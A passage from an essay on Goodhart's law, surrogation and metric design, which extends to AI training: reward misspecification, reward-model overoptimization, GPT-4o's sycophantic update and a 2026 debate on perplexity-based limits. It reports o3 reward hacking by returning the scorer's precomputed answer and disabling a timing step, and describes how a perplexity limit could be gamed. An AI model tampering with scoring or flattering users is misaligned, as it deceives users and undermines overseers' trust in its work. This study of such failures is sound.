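A goal that is merely unstated, like Manheim's wish for readers, can meet this condition, but one that nobody has settled does not. Suppose a school moves two hours a week from art to arithmetic, and test scores rise. If the school exists to prepare pupils for jobs, this may be a success. If it exists to encourage curiosity, the school has raised its metric at the expense of its goal. If the school board has never decided how much each purpose matters, there is no single *G* for the scores to diverge from, so none of the four categories applies. The categories therefore cover the underspecified goals in the September essay's title only when those goals are merely unstated.

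A rival classification has the same limit, since it covers only mistakes about how to reach a target and takes the target's value as given. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz's write-up of work done at the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts failures by what the regulator got wrong about cause and effect: which things influence which, in what way, or how much depends on chance. This is tidier in one respect, because agents don't need their own category. When they game a metric, they make the regulator's picture of the system out of date.

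Manheim saw the gap, and in the November 2018 draft of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* he observes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a goal that is coherent and understood. Citing the September essay, he adds that incoherent or "under-specified" goals often lead people to measure whatever is most convenient. His example is a company that counts a programmer's lines of code because judging how well the code performs is harder.

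Later versions dropped the citation. In the January 2020 revision, Manheim supports a similar sentence with a 2015 blog post by Nate Soares, *Half-assing it with everything you've got*, and the essay appears only in the list of references. In the 2023 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, reference 29 is again Soares's post, and the essay is no longer in the list.

The idea became more prominent in the *Patterns* article, which names four causes of failure, the last being that the goal may be "unknown, incoherent, or conflicting". Manheim illustrates conflict with a committee whose members want incompatible things, so that perhaps no metric can correlate positively with all their goals. Education has all three problems. Schools are supposed to produce satisfied adults, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss how these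 aims fit together.

His best example of a convenient metric replacing a vague goal is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 to measure a scientist's output. A researcher has an index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Hirsch recommended it partly because it was easy to look up in a citation database. Manheim calls "scientific output" a "woefully underspecified" goal, and notes that universities and funders now use the index for tenure and grants anyway. Datasets and software attract fewer citations than papers, so people who produce them get less credit than they deserve.

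### Treating the measure as the goal

The *Patterns* article also calls confusion about goals a key cause of surrogation, a term from accounting research. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use it for managers who act as though a measure were the thing it represents. Surrogation differs from gaming because a manager who surrogates no longer distinguishes the two, whereas the Wells Fargo employees who opened fake accounts must have known that an empty account was worthless to the bank. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation among managers paid on one measure of a strategy than among those paid on several.

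Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether a company's culture also matters. He recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read a short business case and make decisions about it as managers. He randomly assigned them to four conditions, which combined a company culture that emphasized either control or flexibility with either fixed or performance-based pay. Everyone earned $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9 in total, depending on their condition and decisions.

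Performance pay significantly increased surrogation, which agrees with the earlier experiments. Culture had no significant effect, either by itself or on how strongly people responded to pay. This second finding is weaker, because a comparison of roughly 40 people with 40 others can easily miss a moderate effect, and reading a paragraph about a fictional employer is a poor substitute for working there.

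None of these experiments varied how clear the goal was, so they don't test Manheim's claim that vague goals cause surrogation. A later experiment comes closer. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers surrogate less when they help select the strategy. People who help choose a strategy may better understand what the measures are for. But according to Akinyele, the same work suggests that discussing the strategy without having a say in the choice may not be enough. If so, explaining a company's purpose to employees should reduce surrogation less than letting them help decide it.

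### Designing better metrics

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* is mostly about remedies. Designers can anticipate how people will game a metric, combine several measures, keep the metric secret, choose some of its weights afterward or at random, add human judgment, or reward people for meeting a standard instead of maximizing the metric. Manheim gives the drawbacks of each. For instance, people work out a secret metric as they see who gets rewarded, and a limit can become a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could.

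Several of these remedies work only if the goal is already clear. A secret metric motivates people to do what they think the organization wants, so they have to know what that is. Human judges need some idea of what they are judging. Combining measures can help a divided committee, since each faction can include one it cares about. But Manheim warns that the result is unlikely to be coherent and that employees may not know what to aim for.

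When goals are unsettled, Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise first, but admits that this isn't worthwhile for many small decisions. If discussion fails, he thinks rewarding people on an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing. An organization can still collect the numbers without attaching rewards to them and treat them like a strange engine noise, which seldom identifies the fault but is a good reason to stop and look.

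## Metrics and vague goals in AI training

Manheim's essay is about people and organizations, and makes no claim about training AI. Manheim and Garrabrant connected Goodhart's law to AI in 2018. They argued that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they are especially critical in AI, which offers more of that power.

The essay's terms apply most easily to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries answers or actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The reward is the metric, the designers' intention is the goal, and training supplies the optimization pressure.

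A model can exploit a flaw in its reward without noticing it, whereas an employee has to notice a loophole in the bonus formula before using it. If a few of the model's answers happen to exploit the flaw, training makes such answers more common, whether or not the model represents the reward at all. A company can also manage without metrics if it has to, but reinforcement learning can't begin without a way to score answers, so designers have to supply a number even when they have only a rough idea of what they want.

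### Rewards that leave something out

The closest formal counterpart to the essay is a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The model represents the world as a list of attributes, all of which people value. In the paper's running example, a company builds a content recommendation system and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The reward depends on only some of the attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

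Under these assumptions, a system that maximizes the reward will push every omitted attribute to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that this makes people worse off without limit roughly when the gains from the rewarded attributes diminish while the losses from the omitted ones can keep growing.

In an invented example of this pattern, a company's true utility is ln *A* + ln *W*, where *A* is advertising revenue, *W* is well-being, and *A* + *W* is at most 10. The system is rewarded only for *A*. It starts at *A* = 1 and *W* = 9, where utility is 2.2. As it shifts resources toward advertising, utility rises to its maximum of 3.2 at *A* = 5, and somebody who watched only this far would conclude that the reward worked. Utility then falls back to 2.2 at *A* = 9 and to −2.3 at *A* = 9.99, with no lower limit as *W* approaches zero.

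Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. One is to have the system leave the omitted attributes as they are. If the company starts at *A* = 1 and *W* = 4, with half its resources unused, a system that holds *W* at 4 can raise *A* to 6, and utility reaches 3.2 again. But the system then needs information about the omitted attributes, which is hard to provide if nobody could write them into the reward. The other fix is for the designers to keep revising the reward as the system works. An incomplete reward can be useful for a while, so they can replace it before the omitted attributes fall too far. This requires a system that moves slowly enough, or pauses often enough, for them to notice the decline.

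This resembles the contractor in Holmström and Milgrom's paper who neglects everything except finishing on time. It also shares that paper's limitation when used to explain vague goals, because the company's utility is exact and only the reward is incomplete. Revising the reward helps designers who recognize a bad result when they see it, but designers who disagree about how much advertising revenue a unit of well-being is worth will also disagree about the revision.

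### When more optimization stops helping

Errors in a reward don't always lead to harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier example of regressional failure, a higher score still predicts a better result. If enormous errors are more common than that, the highest scores may come almost entirely from errors, and selecting for them achieves little or nothing.

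*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines the causes of such errors. It shows that a system that learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy that conflicts with the true goal. The paper's formalism separates three structures. In the familiar one, a hidden factor influences both the proxy and the goal, as with the grades in Manheim's two statistics courses. The second is called "mirror confounding", and the third, adapted from earlier work, is called "cascading". The resulting conflict resembles the causal failures in the 2018 classification, except that the mistake can arise while the system is learning.

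*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, reports the standard experiment on reward optimization. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize a language model against its predictions. Finding out when this goes wrong would require asking people about a huge number of answers, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies for it.

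They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gain in the gold score closely followed

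*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The α term describes how much the first steps help, and the β term how quickly the help runs out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling does best at *d* = 2.5, where the gold score has risen by 1.25. That corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16, for more than forty times the work.

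Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, generally allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what Garrabrant called extremal failure. The experiment isolates the effect because the gold model, a computer program that can score any answer, stands in for the goal. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how far the gold model differs from what people want.

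By 2025, reinforcement learning on programming tasks had made a different failure common, in which the model interferes with the scoring. Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes, of the evaluation group METR, reported many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, they asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make code run as fast as possible. Instead, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and disabled a step the program needed to time the code accurately.

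METR found this kind of cheating in 39 of o3's 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it found 8 cases in 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR thinks o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there. When METR asked o3 afterward whether its behavior had matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

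These goals were clear. Everyone involved wanted faster code, and o3 could report that it hadn't provided any. The case is closer to the fake accounts at Wells Fargo than to Manheim's screenshots, and it supports the view that a metric can displace even a clear goal.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

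OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and has to decide how much each one counts. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

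A signal can have this effect without anyone wanting more flattery. In an invented example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users rate them 4 and 9. The honest answer wins by 6.4 to 5.8 if the ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 6.6 to 5.8 if they count for 40%. Training then favors flattery, even though the primary signal still ranks the honest answer higher.

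OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

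Manheim's term "overpowered metric" is relative, and it fits this case well because the ratings became too strong when the force opposing them weakened. The decision to release the update also fits his claim that people use measures to justify what they do, since the decision-makers gave favorable numbers more weight than a few testers' unease, which nobody had measured.

The claim that the goal was underspecified is harder to support. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025. But OpenAI hadn't built a test for sycophancy, so the rule had little influence on the release. The company also hadn't settled, at least in numbers, how much weight to give users' immediate approval relative to everything else. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings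 contributed compared with the other changes.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

A proposal to slow AI development also paired a vague goal with a precise metric. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to adopt common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached some concrete milestone.

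Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower values indicating better predictions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from a very large collection of text to assign a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

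Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from this one process, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's own figures for the first time. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports, they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. (These are on the logarithmic scale of the loss, since perplexity itself can't be less than 1.)

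Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the limits a larger purpose, which was to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

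Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

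| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A low loss implies some minimum capability, but a model with a high loss can still be very capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes a similar observation about OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Such a limit would matter more now, because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

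Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely be built. It would give zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones and think it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For instance, a company might have ordinary technical reasons to change how its model divides text into pieces.

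The third drawback is that companies could shift their effort to reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to cause this shift, and he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of behavior people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit on one metric could therefore lead companies to optimize harder against others that are even less reliable.

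Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. He named four problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining, and asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed.

Even that cruder limit might do some good. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly to them, especially if they had no other way to improve their models. Larsen and colleagues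 still favor a limit, because it would give people more time and companies could amend it as they discovered loopholes. They worry more that unused improvements in training methods would accumulate and could be adopted quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He chose these measures because he wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, whereas Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people. A model could cross one of these lines without crossing the other, and perplexity doesn't directly show when a model has crossed either, since there is no obvious way to convert a loss of 0.8 into a level of human ability. No company has adopted the limit yet, so perplexity isn't an overpowered metric, but it could become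 one if companies agreed on a number before agreeing on its purpose.

### Values where instructions run out

Manheim proposed a mission as the remedy for an overpowered metric. OpenAI took a comparable approach in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), though there is no sign that Manheim influenced it. The company dropped much of its detailed style guidance and organized the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

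Wilson expected a mission to guide employees when nobody was watching them, and OpenAI similarly wants a model to serve what people value and to treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of it. Manheim would keep metrics alongside the mission, and OpenAI keeps firm boundaries and human oversight as well. Both approaches also depend on somebody having worked out what the purpose requires. For example, when a user wants help with a reckless plan, "care" and "human agency" support different responses, and the model has to weigh them.

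AI models differ from employees in where their aims come from. Employees already have aims when they are hired, so an employer has to persuade them to care about its mission or connect it to something they already care about. The health workers in Khan's experiment, for example, had presumably cared about mothers and children before they saw a video. Training forms a model's aims, as far as it has any, so developers can try to shape them directly, which employers cannot do.

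Instilling values through training also brings back the original problem. Khan could offer the mission to workers on a fixed salary, with no bonus attached, but developers who use reinforcement learning to instill a value have to score answers for how well they express it. If the scoring favors answers that merely sound caring, training will produce more of those, and the value will become another proxy. OpenAI is exploring methods meant to teach models why its principles matter, which might carry over better to situations that nobody scored. But understanding a purpose doesn't guarantee acting on it. For example, o3 cheated even though it could tell METR afterward that the user hadn't wanted that.
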